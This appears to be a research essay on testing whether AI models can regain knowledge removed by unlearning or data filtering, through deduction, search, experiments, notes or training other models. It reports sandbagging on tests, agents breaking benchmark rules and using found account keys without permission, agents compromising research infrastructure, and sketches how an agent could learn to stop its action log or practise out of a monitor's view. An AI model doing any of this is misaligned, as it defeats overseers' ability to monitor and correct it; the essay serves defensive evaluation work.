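In the comments under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a reader asked Roger to imagine a magical scalpel that cuts everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The reader suspected this would leave "a giant HP-shaped hole". A little fine-tuning on the books might then let the model work out the rest, even though the information was gone. If so, a test based on fine-tuning would be too strict. The reader suggested that developers might have to fill the hole with made-up material.

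Roger doubted that the test was too strict. He asked how a developer could be confident that a misuser won't extract the information if Harry Potter can be recovered so easily from the hole. He added that a misaligned model might also detect the hole and use it to answer questions when it had a strong incentive to. He conceded that this depends on how the developer made the hole, and gave his example of facts turned into their opposites.

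Neither of them cited an experiment, and the exchange mixes three abilities that an assessor should test separately. Noticing that knowledge is missing is probably the easiest. A model that knows a lot about bacteria and fungi but nothing about viruses could infer that someone had removed the subject, particularly if it has read about unlearning. This inference doesn't restore any virology, but the model would know what to look for if it ever gets a search engine.

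Recovering the removed knowledge is much harder than noticing that it is missing, because the model can only deduce what follows from what it still knows. A model might work out that the Harry Potter books must have had a villain, but it could not work out his name.

How easily a model can work out the truth from a false fact depends on how the developer chose the false fact. If it is the opposite of the truth, the model can easily reverse it. But if the developer replaced each date with a random one from the same century, knowing that a date is false rules out only one of 100 possible years. Random replacements are therefore much safer than opposites, provided they don't contradict other things the model knows.

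An assessor can tell the model that some of its knowledge may be missing or false, ask it to say where, and then ask for its best reconstruction of the original material. Asking the same questions of a model trained without that material shows how much of the reconstruction is ordinary guesswork.

### When a low score may be a choice

All these tests assume that the model is trying to answer correctly. A multiple-choice exam on dangerous pathogens is fairly easy to recognise as a test, and a misaligned model that recognises it might get the answers wrong on purpose, so that its developers believe the unlearning worked and release it.

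Crude sandbagging can be detected when a model scores far below chance. On 400 four-option questions, blind guessing should score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of tests. A model that scores 12% must be able to identify many of the right answers in order to avoid them. A more careful model would pick answers at random, and its score would be indistinguishable from that of a model that lacked the knowledge.

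Models now often remark in their reasoning that they are being tested. Infobae, a news site, describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that OpenAI used in a post about measuring alignment. The study compared six models' reasoning in a test of whether they respect warnings with their reasoning in similar situations from logs of real programming work. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6–23.5% of the real ones. These figures cover only what the models wrote, so they leave out cases where a model recognised the test without saying so.

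All six models did worse when they suspected a test than they did in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This seems to be because they often misjudged what the testers wanted. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test and real cases matched only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

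This shows that a score can depend heavily on what a model believes the tester is looking for. A model that believed the tester wanted ignorance could act ignorant, though this is not evidence that any of the models hid knowledge. OpenAI expects the problem to grow, since each generation of models has been better at spotting tests. Inconsistent replies from simulated tools can be enough to reveal that a model is being tested.

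Deeb and Roger's split test avoids part of this problem. Training penalises every wrong answer, whatever the cause, so it pushes a model that is withholding correct answers to give them.

Researchers have tested this reasoning on models they trained to underperform. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to give a stronger model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to copy a weaker model's answers otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" During training, 80% of the prompts that called for a weak answer contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the right one. Fine-tuning on a few good solutions often restored the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning was less dependable when the testers had no good solutions to train on.

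The experiment supports the split test, but its models had only learned a habit and had no incentive to protect it. Roger describes how the test could be fooled. A developer, or someone who had tampered with the training, could make a model forget dangerous facts on ordinary prompts but recall them when it sees a password. If the forgetting also resisted fine-tuning, the test would find nothing, even though the facts were still in the weights. Roger thinks there is no hope of resisting fine-tuning well against an attacker with full access and decent resources, and the test depends on this. If a defence did resist fine-tuning, a low score would be harder to trust.

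The split test also measures recall better than reasoning. A model that learns to give short, correct answers about known facts may still hide its ability to derive new ones. To test that ability, the assessor should train the model on problems it has to work out, letting it reason and rewarding right answers, then test it on new problems of the same kind.

The assessor can check the whole procedure by password-locking a copy of the model before unlearning, so that the copy hides what it knows about some harmless subject. If the procedure can't recover that knowledge, a low score on the real target is weak evidence that the model lacks the target knowledge.

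## Testing what the model can look up, try out and remember

A model that cannot recall or deduce a removed fact may still get it from outside its weights. A search engine lets it read about the subject, running programs lets it test its guesses, and saving files lets it keep what it learns for later tasks. A closed-book quiz is a poor guide to what a model with these tools could do, so assessors should test the model with every tool it will have when deployed.

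### Supplying the missing passage

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from WMDP biology papers. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The right answer is often the longest option in WMDP, so they told Claude to avoid that pattern.

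The closed-book version of the test gave the models only the question and its four options. The open-book version added the abstract to the prompt, so the models did not have to search for anything. O'Brien and colleagues liken the open-book version to a search tool with perfect results, because the prompt contained no irrelevant, misleading or contradictory text.

The filtered model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing without the abstracts, but much higher with them, nearly matching the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores without giving exact figures. They suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine the abstract with its own knowledge. They had prompted Claude to write questions that required solid background knowledge as well as the paper, which fits this explanation.

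They then repeated the test on filtered models that also had circuit breaking, the safeguard that redirects a model's activations on harmful text. These models failed to answer even when the abstract contained the answer. Circuit breaking disrupts the processing of a subject, so it affects text the model is reading as well as facts in its weights, whereas filtering only keeps facts out of the weights.

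Circuit breaking therefore did well on the open-book test, although it had quickly failed against fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, all the defences failed.

The combined attack is the relevant test for a person with the weights. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool themselves, so the model probably adds little to what they could already do. For a misaligned model, the relevant comparison is between what it could do with the passage and without it, and that difference was large for the filtered model.

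Circuit breaking is more useful against a misaligned model that can't change its own weights than against a person who holds them, because the model can't remove it by fine-tuning. The company's own updates might still undo the circuit breaking, so the open-book test is also worth repeating after each update.

Circuit breaking also stops the model from helping a biologist who has a good reason to read these papers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering may have an advantage here, because a company hosting a filtered model could connect it to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only. The company would then have to protect the database from the model as well, because an agent that found a way in could read the material that had been filtered out of its training data.

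### Learning a subject from supplied text

The open-book test measures something close to reading comprehension, because each abstract contains the answer to its question. Carrying out a long procedure or defeating an unfamiliar monitoring system requires learning many connected facts and applying them to a new problem. The better a model can do this with information in its context, the more in-context learning can replace the training that a filter prevented.

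*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in ordinary models. Specialists wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge unlikely to be in the models' training data, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. They invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real facts, and drew on obscure or very recent sources. The contexts average about 10,000 tokens, and the longest has 65,000. One model solved under 1% of the tasks without the contexts, so nearly all its success with them depended on the supplied text.

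The table gives the share of tasks solved by GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, and the average for all ten.

| What the model has to learn | Example | GPT-5.1 (%) | Average of ten models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | A fictional country's case law | 25.3 | 17.9 |
| A system of rules | A new programming language | 23.7 | 17.3 |
| A procedure | The manual for a fleet of delivery drones | 23.8 | 18.5 |
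| Patterns in data, or how a simulated world behaves | Measurements of electrons in a magnetic field | 18.1 | 11.7 |

These scores look low partly because the marking is strict. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer has to meet all of them. If a model met each criterion independently with probability r, its chance of passing a typical task would be

r^16.6

For r = 0.92, this is about 25%. A model that solves only a quarter of the tasks could therefore be getting more than nine tenths of the details right. Real errors tend to cluster, so the share of correct details is probably lower than that, but it could still be much higher than the share of tasks solved. Some of the criteria also concern format. More than a third of GPT-5.1's failed answers contained a formatting error, which would hardly matter to a misuser or a misaligned model.

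Mistakes in using the context would matter more. GPT-5.1 ignored part of the context in 55.3% of its failures and misused part of it in 61.5%, with some answers doing both. Stronger models ignored less of the context but still often misused it. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro had to use a software manual to plan a drone delivery of hazardous goods. It correctly refused to use a command that was not in the manual, but it left out the required request for permission to fly and did not enter which drone to send or where to send it.

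Models did best at applying explicit rules. On questions about supplied laws and regulations, where a model mostly has to find the right provision and apply it, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Models did much worse at giving legal advice, which requires judgment about a complicated situation, and one model scored more than 25 percentage points lower on it. Most models also solved less than 15% of the tasks on new mathematical systems.

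Models were generally worst at working out a pattern that nobody had stated, but this depended on the data. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of tasks based on experimental results but only 16.8% of those based on observational records, compared with 23.7% overall. Most models scored below 11% on simulated environments. An assessor should therefore test the particular kind of knowledge a developer removed. A model may pick up a written list of monitoring rules more easily than the judgment to tell which actions a human reviewer would find suspicious.

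Long inputs made the tasks harder. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell by over 20 percentage points between the shortest inputs (under 15,000 tokens) and the longest (over 120,000). Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, although GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1. Elaborate prompting hasn't solved the problem either. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods on CL-bench and found that they gained little over putting the whole context in the prompt.

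### How context compares with training

A model's context holds far less text than a fine-tuning attack uses. O'Brien and colleagues' main attack used 24,453 papers of roughly 6,000 tokens each, and CL-bench's longest context would hold about ten of them. But an adversary doesn't need to learn the whole subject. The right ten papers might give a model what it needs for one task without any training, and it can read ten others for the next.

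Neither experiment shows how well this works when a filtered model without background in the subject has to learn something difficult from several papers written for specialists. The CL-bench models had ordinary training, so a model reading a fictional country's laws already understood what a law was. The models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked the specialist knowledge, but their questions were short and the answers were in the text they were given.

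*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives some reason to expect that models will struggle to use reference material on subjects filtered out of their training. When its filtered models answered medical questions, they repeated medical terms from the question but almost always used them wrongly. One reply called bone cysts "a type of bacteria". However, these models had at most 1.8 billion weights, and they were not given a textbook with the questions.

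An assessor can test this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same material in increasing amounts: one passage, a full paper, then the paper with a textbook chapter. The tasks should require the model to apply the material as well as find answers in it. If the filtered model catches up with the unfiltered one once it has the chapter, it mainly lacked background knowledge that is available in any library.

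### Finding the right source

In use, a model with a search engine has to choose its own queries and decide which results to trust. Removing a subject from the model's knowledge may make both harder. A model that has never read about a laboratory method may not know what the method is called or notice when a website describes it wrongly.

A model trained on filtered data may still search in roughly the right place. The token-filtering researchers trained simple classifiers on their models' activations. The classifiers for filtered models separated medical from non-medical text nearly as well as those for unfiltered models, but they were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model might therefore identify a paper as medical but have more difficulty choosing the right one. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not ask the models to search.

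Search can also increase harmful output from models with no filtering or unlearning. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports a strong correlation (0.75) between how harmful search agents' answers were and whether the agents had searched, particularly with unsafe queries. The correlation weakened or partly reversed on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, since those already produced harmful answers without a search. These results are a good reason to leave search on during a safety test, although a correlation doesn't prove that searching caused the harm.

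An assessor can find out where a model has difficulty by running the same tasks in three settings. The assessor first supplies the right passage, then hides it in an offline library of thousands of documents, and finally lets the model search the live web. A model that succeeds with the passage but fails with the library has trouble searching, which a better search tool might fix. The offline library also gives every model the same sources, whereas the web changes from week to week.

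The assessor should check that the offline settings have no internet access, because AI agents reached outside systems during tests in 2026.

### Learning by experiment

A model can find out some things by experiment even if they are not in any document it can open. Suppose a developer has removed an AI agent's knowledge of the program that records its actions. The agent can change one of the program's settings and check whether the record keeps growing. If the record stops growing, the agent has found out how to stop the recording.

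How quickly a model learns this way depends on how much each experiment reveals. Suppose a setting has 1,024 possible values and only one works. If the program replies only that a value is wrong, the model needs about 512 tries on average. If it also reports whether the value is too high or too low, each try rules out half of the remaining values, and ten are enough because

2¹⁰ = 1,024

Programmers write detailed error messages to help people fix mistakes, and these messages help a model do the same. A developer who removes a model's knowledge of a security system may gain more protection if the system also gives uninformative replies to agents that have no reason to change it.

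Laboratory biology gives much poorer feedback. An experiment can take days or weeks, uses up materials, and needs a person or a machine to carry it out. When it fails, the result often doesn't reveal why. Suppose a procedure depends on 20 details and a model gets each one right with probability 0.95. The chance that it gets all 20 right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The model could find out which part of a program is wrong in minutes by testing the parts separately, but in a laboratory experiment it might know only that nothing grew.

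How long a removal lasts therefore depends on how long each try takes. If a model without the target knowledge needs 50 tries on average and each takes ten seconds, it will typically succeed in about eight minutes. If each try takes a week and the tries are run one at a time, it will need almost a year. Someone with a large laboratory could shorten this by running many experiments at once.

For a software subject, an assessor should always include a test in which the model can run code and has enough time to make many attempts. For biology, a test without a laboratory leaves out less, provided the assessor also considers what a person working with the model could do. In Hong and colleagues' trial, few novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks, which suggests that this learning is slow even in a well-equipped laboratory.

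### Repeated tries and the chance of getting caught

A small chance of success per try becomes a large one if a model can keep trying. Suppose that after removal a model has a 2% chance of success on each try, that the tries are independent, and that the model can reliably tell when it has succeeded. Its chance of succeeding at least once in n tries is

S = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success per try. With p = 0.02 and n = 100, S is about 87%. An assessor who gave the model a single try would probably see it fail and might conclude that the removal had worked.

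Monitoring changes the result. Suppose that each failed try also carries a 5% chance that a monitor notices it and a person shuts the model down. Each try now has three possible outcomes. The model succeeds with probability 0.02, fails and gets caught with probability 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049, or fails unnoticed and tries again. Only the first two outcomes end the process, so the chance that it ends in success is

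S = p / (p + (1 − p)q) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.049) ≈ 29%

where q is the chance that the monitor notices a failed try. The model can't raise this figure by working for longer, because every further try also carries a risk of getting caught.

The next table compares three models. One still has the target knowledge and succeeds on half its tries, while the other two have lost some or most of it.

| Chance of success per try | Success within 100 tries, no monitoring | Eventual success, if the monitor notices 5% of failed tries |
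|---|---|---|
| 50% (knowledge still present) | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 2% | 87% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 9% |

This monitor does little to stop a model that has the knowledge, because the model seldom fails. Removal without monitoring mostly delays the model, since even with a 0.5% chance per try, it would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. The two are much more effective together, because removal makes the model fail more often and each failure gives the monitor another chance to detect the attempt.

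Real models will depart from the assumptions behind these figures, sometimes in ways that help them avoid detection. They might get better at hiding their attempts, or make them look like ordinary mistakes. They might also practise where the monitor doesn't reach. If an agent can install its own copy of the recording program and experiment on that, it can fail hundreds of times without raising an alarm and then make one successful change to the real system. A company that relies on monitoring should therefore also monitor the places where agents can practise.

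The result also depends on the assumption that the check is reliable. Suppose that no one is monitoring the model, but its own check accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. By the same calculation, the first answer it accepts has only a 29% chance of being right. Running a program is often a good check because the program either runs or crashes, but a biologist's protocol can look plausible on paper and still be wrong.

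Tries on the same problem also aren't fully independent. A model that misunderstands a problem may make the same mistake every time. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested an agent running GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

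In the most extreme case, a model with an average success rate of 2% would always solve 2% of problems and never solve the others, so a hundred tries would be no better than one. But a few failures don't prove that a problem is impossible for the model. METR runs each task six times, and a model with a 2% chance per try would fail all six 89% of the time. An assessor who wants to rule out such small chances has to run the important tasks many more than six times.

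### How long a task models can complete

How many tries a model can make, and how well it can build on them, depends partly on how long it can work without losing track of the task. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in time a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length and finds the length at which the rate is 50%.

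In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It has not measured every new model, so the chart may not include the most capable ones.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours. When models complete such tasks, they are typically several times faster. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones. The human times also come from people with little knowledge of the particular project, who need longer than someone who works on it every day. A model with this horizon therefore can't necessarily do two days of any expert's work. Horizons in other fields can be very different, so the figure is more informative about a model trying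 to get past a security system than about one planning a biology experiment.

The time horizon also doesn't limit how many times a model can repeat a short task. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and treats a search through millions of words for one fact the same way. A model with a short horizon could therefore find a removed fact by reading thousands of documents one at a time or by trying every possible value of a setting. It would have more trouble with an investigation in which each result changes what to do next.

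### What the model keeps in its notes

Notes let a model continue such an investigation after its context fills up or a session ends. They can also gradually replace the removed knowledge. A model that spends one task learning how a monitoring system works, and saves a summary, can begin the next task with that knowledge. An assessor would miss this by testing the model only with empty notes, or by testing it once when it is new and not again after months of use.

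Notes may help models that struggle with long inputs, because a page of conclusions is easier to use than 100 pages of sources. But if a model misreads a paper and saves the error in its notes, later sessions may build on it, especially in a subject the model knows too little about to notice the mistake. The model has more opportunities to find such an error in software than in biology.

To measure the effect of notes, an assessor can run a series of related tasks twice, once letting the model keep its notes from task to task and once deleting them after each task. If the model improves only when it keeps its notes, the notes are restoring the missing knowledge. The assessor should then read them to see what the model has learned and whether a reviewer at the company would have recognised it as target knowledge, since a model might write in abbreviations that mean little to anyone else.

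A company can act on the result without retraining the model. It can delete the model's notes after a set period, keep notes from one project out of another, or scan them for the removed subject. These measures make the model less useful on long projects, so a company needs to know how much protection they provide before adopting them.

### Comparing a filtered and an unfiltered agent

The most informative test would combine all of this. An assessor would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same long task, with the same tools, and compare how often each succeeds and how long it takes. The models should differ only in whether they learned the target knowledge in training. Both should also do some long tasks that don't need that knowledge, because a filtered model that does worse on those too may be a weaker agent overall.

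The time a model takes is as important as whether it succeeds. Suppose that both models eventually complete 80% of the tasks, but the unfiltered one usually takes an hour and the filtered one ten. Filtering would have given the company nine more hours to notice what the model was doing, and a longer trail of searches and failed attempts, but the final scores would not show this. The assessor should therefore record the time, searches and failed attempts too, and have a monitor watch both models to see which one it catches more often.

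Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. O'Brien and colleagues asked single questions and supplied the passages themselves, and the token-filtering researchers did not give their models long tasks with tools.

Matched models exist. The download page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* alongside versions with filters of several strengths and with circuit breaking. But these models would make poor agents, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them well before they matched other open-weight models of the same size, and never trained them to follow instructions. If the filtered and unfiltered models both failed every long task, comparing them would reveal nothing about filtering. Training them to act as agents might help, as long as the new training data didn't contain the biology that was filtered out.

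A capable model that has unlearned the subject would be a cheaper substitute for one trained on filtered data. But if it succeeded at the task, the assessor would have to work out whether it had looked the knowledge up or recovered it from its own weights.

Invented material avoids this problem. The assessor could write the manual for a fictional computer system, much as CL-bench's specialists did, and build a working version of the system. They would then fine-tune one copy of a strong model on the manual and give a second copy the same amount of training on an unrelated manual. The second copy couldn't have any suppressed knowledge of the system. The assessor could put the manual in an offline library, let both copies experiment on the system, and measure how quickly the second copy catches up with the first.

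The test would need many tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 40%, an assessor needs about 100 independent results from each model. Running ten tasks ten times each would not provide these, because a model tends to get the same task right or wrong every time. Long tasks are expensive to write and run, which may be one reason the test is still missing.

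## Checking whether the model can train models

A misaligned model that can't change any weights can't carry out a fine-tuning attack. Most models can't change weights, because people decide what to train. But companies now use AI agents to train models, and an agent that can start a training job can do some of what a person with the weights can do. An assessor should check which models a misaligned model could train, and how well, before dismissing the tamper-resistance results for it.

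### Which weights an agent can reach

An agent that starts a training job normally changes a copy of some model, not the weights it is running on. If it fine-tunes a copy of itself on virology papers, only the copy learns virology. The agent doesn't benefit unless the copy later replaces it or the agent can send the copy questions and read the answers.

Agents that do AI research inside a company probably have the most access. They may prepare training data, write training code and monitor the runs, and the models they work on can include their own successors. Agents may also be able to reach more than the company has permitted. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated software environments for training, then restored it with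 more restrictions.

An agent outside a laboratory might have a budget or a cloud account. It could use these to buy fine-tuning for a hosted model, possibly the one it runs on, or to rent processors and train an open-weight model. A company that sells fine-tuning can screen the training examples and reapply its unlearning afterwards, but nobody does this for a model on a rented machine.

The developer has the least control once other people have the weights. Someone who runs an open-weight agent at home may keep the weights on the same disk the agent uses for its work. Whether the weights were released or stolen, the developer doesn't choose which tools the agent gets, so it can't promise that the model will have no access to its weights.

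### How well agents train models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this skill by giving agents a base model (one that has had only pretraining), a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 processor. The agents got no starter code or training data. They were not allowed to train on the test questions or submit a different model, and another language model checked for cheating. Four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights each, and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations.

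The best agent in March 2026, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2% on a weighted average of the benchmarks. The versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions scored 51.1%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports much higher scores for later agents on the same tasks.

| Who trained the base models | All seven benchmarks (%) | Calling software functions (%) | Graduate-level science (%) |
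|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 1.8 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 94.4 | 30.1 |
| TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 92.0 | 31.8 |
| The models' developers | 51.1 | 85.0 | 36.2 |

TrainExplorer is a group of agents that choose methods from a library of over 300 research papers and change one part of the training at a time. It runs on the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which scored only 31.7% with a standard coding tool. An assessor who tests a model with only one piece of agent software may therefore underestimate how well it can train other models.

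The agents beat the developers at calling software functions partly because they had to improve only one skill, whereas a developer wants a model good at many things. But agents have also matched a developer across several skills when they had more time. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours training Qwen3-4B, one of the PostTrainBench base models, for six tasks. Their model scored 67.3%, compared with 66.5% for the developer's version, and the two did about equally well on a second set of tasks held back for checking. The agents used public data, and the project cost about $12,000.

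These results are more informative about eliciting fine-tuning than about teaching fine-tuning. Much of what the agents achieved was getting a base model to answer in the right format. When Rank and colleagues dropped the chat format and showed the base models a few worked examples, the models' average score rose from 7.5% to 18.1% without further training, about two thirds of Opus 4.6's gain. On the science questions, even TrainExplorer scored only about seven points above the 25% expected from guessing. All the base models had ordinary pretraining, so no agent had to teach a model a subject that a developer had filtered out of the pretraining data.

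Still, restoring a removed subject may be easier than doing well on PostTrainBench, because researchers have already published fine-tuning attacks that work. The main attack in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than nine hours on one H100, so it would just fit within the benchmark's time limit. Agents have also become good at repeating other people's experiments. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

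Agents can also recover from ordinary mistakes. In one PostTrainBench attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a four-billion-weight model better at programming. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, timed out with most of the training unfinished. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing-file error that stopped the new model from loading, and then trained again on up to 30,000 examples. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3% in just over nine hours. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62, and Rank and colleagues estimate that the processor time for an attempt costs up to about $30.

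### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies have started to publish figures on the share of their research that agents do. These figures are self-reported, and they cover research in general, so they don't show how often agents run fine-tuning jobs without help.

OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Over six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used another AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded.

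Anthropic proposed a similar measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by this measure, Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic got the figure by collecting about 15,000 tasks from internal records and having Claude study how staff did them. A separate Claude model then rated the level of automation, so Anthropic's own model produced the ratings as well as much of the work.

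METR's review of Anthropic is more independent, though Anthropic invited the review and controlled what METR could publish. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use. It also found that researchers mainly used the models as assistants. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

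That limit offers little reassurance about fine-tuning attacks, because teaching a model an existing subject by a known method isn't an important contribution to research. The figures are also evidence of how much access agents have. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. It made more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked over 20,000 actions. That figure doesn't show how many harmful actions it missed. An unauthorised fine-tuning run might be hard to notice in a company whose agents start training jobs every day.

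### Weights, computing and data

Once a model can run training jobs, the results about people who fine-tune models also apply to it. Like those people, it needs weights to train, computing power, and data containing the target knowledge.

Of these, an agent working for an ordinary customer usually has the most trouble getting its own weights, though it could train an open-weight model instead. A research agent inside a laboratory may have access to both.

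Computing power is rarely a constraint for small models. The $35 attack from *Deep Ignorance* would need about 145 times as much computation on a model with a trillion weights, which would cost roughly $5,000 at the same prices. It would also need many processors at once to hold the weights. An agent with a small budget couldn't afford this, but the cost might be negligible for a large laboratory.

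How much data the model needs depends on whether the developer removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. Łucki and colleagues restored most of a model's suppressed knowledge of a subject by fine-tuning it on ten harmless passages, so a model that can fine-tune a suppressed copy of itself needs very little data. If the knowledge is gone, data is likely to be the scarcest of the three inside a laboratory. Papers on virology are public, but the most dangerous details may not be, and details of a company's monitoring may exist only in its private files.

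### Why a model might read instead

A model that has found a document containing the target knowledge can read it in seconds. Retraining a copy of itself on the document takes hours and costs money, and the model still has to put that copy to use.

Fine-tuning can also alter a model's behaviour on other subjects, and the model might have no reliable way to check the retrained copy's aims. A misaligned model that wanted to keep its aims would therefore have a reason to avoid retraining, whereas text in its context would not change its weights. This argument assumes that the model cares about preserving its aims and understands the risk. A short run that trains only a few added weights might not deter it.

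A model could also consult another model that never lost the knowledge. If an agent can reach an open-weight model that knows virology, asking it would usually be faster than retraining itself. Some PostTrainBench agents took a similar shortcut, breaking the rules by downloading a finished model instead of training the one they had. Others found account keys and used them without permission to generate training data.

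Training is more useful when reading documents in context doesn't work. In *Deep Ignorance*, models with circuit breaking couldn't use the supplied abstracts until after fine-tuning, whereas filtered models could use them immediately. The ability to run training jobs therefore weakens circuit breaking more than filtering, at least for short documents. Training might also help with a subject too large for the context window, or let a model keep the knowledge after the company deletes the model's notes.

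### What to establish about the deployment

Before dismissing tamper-resistance results as irrelevant to the model, an assessor should get answers to these questions:

- Can the model start a training job, or change the code or data for one? Which models could the job train?
- Are its weights public, or stored anywhere that its tools can read?
- Can it spend money or use an account that sells fine-tuning or rents out processors, and how much can it use before a person has to approve?
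- Can it reach text containing the target knowledge, the data that a filter removed, or a model that still has the knowledge?
- Can it put a newly trained model into use, or send it questions, without a person's approval?
- Does anyone monitor the training jobs themselves, including what data goes into them?

The assessor should check the answers against the permissions on the company's systems, because a policy may forbid something that the software allows. If the model can't train any copy of itself or use a model that someone else has trained, the effort a fine-tuning attack takes is little evidence of the risk from the model itself, but the split test is still relevant. The answers go out of date whenever the model gets a new tool.

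If the model can train others, the assessor can adapt PostTrainBench to measure the danger. The base model would be a copy from which the developer has removed a harmless subject, using the same method as on the real target, and the benchmark would be a private set of questions on that subject. The agent would get the computing power and documents it would have in use. The assessor should record separately whether the agent retrained the copy, read the answers or found another model that could answer the questions, since each calls for a different safeguard.

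*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) offers a better design for an agent that can only buy fine-tuning. Its agents submit data and choose a few settings, while the rest of the training process stays fixed. They work in five rounds of at most 15 million tokens each. The maximum total, 75 million, is about a quarter of what the main *Deep Ignorance* attack used, so an assessor would have to raise the limit if a real customer could buy more.
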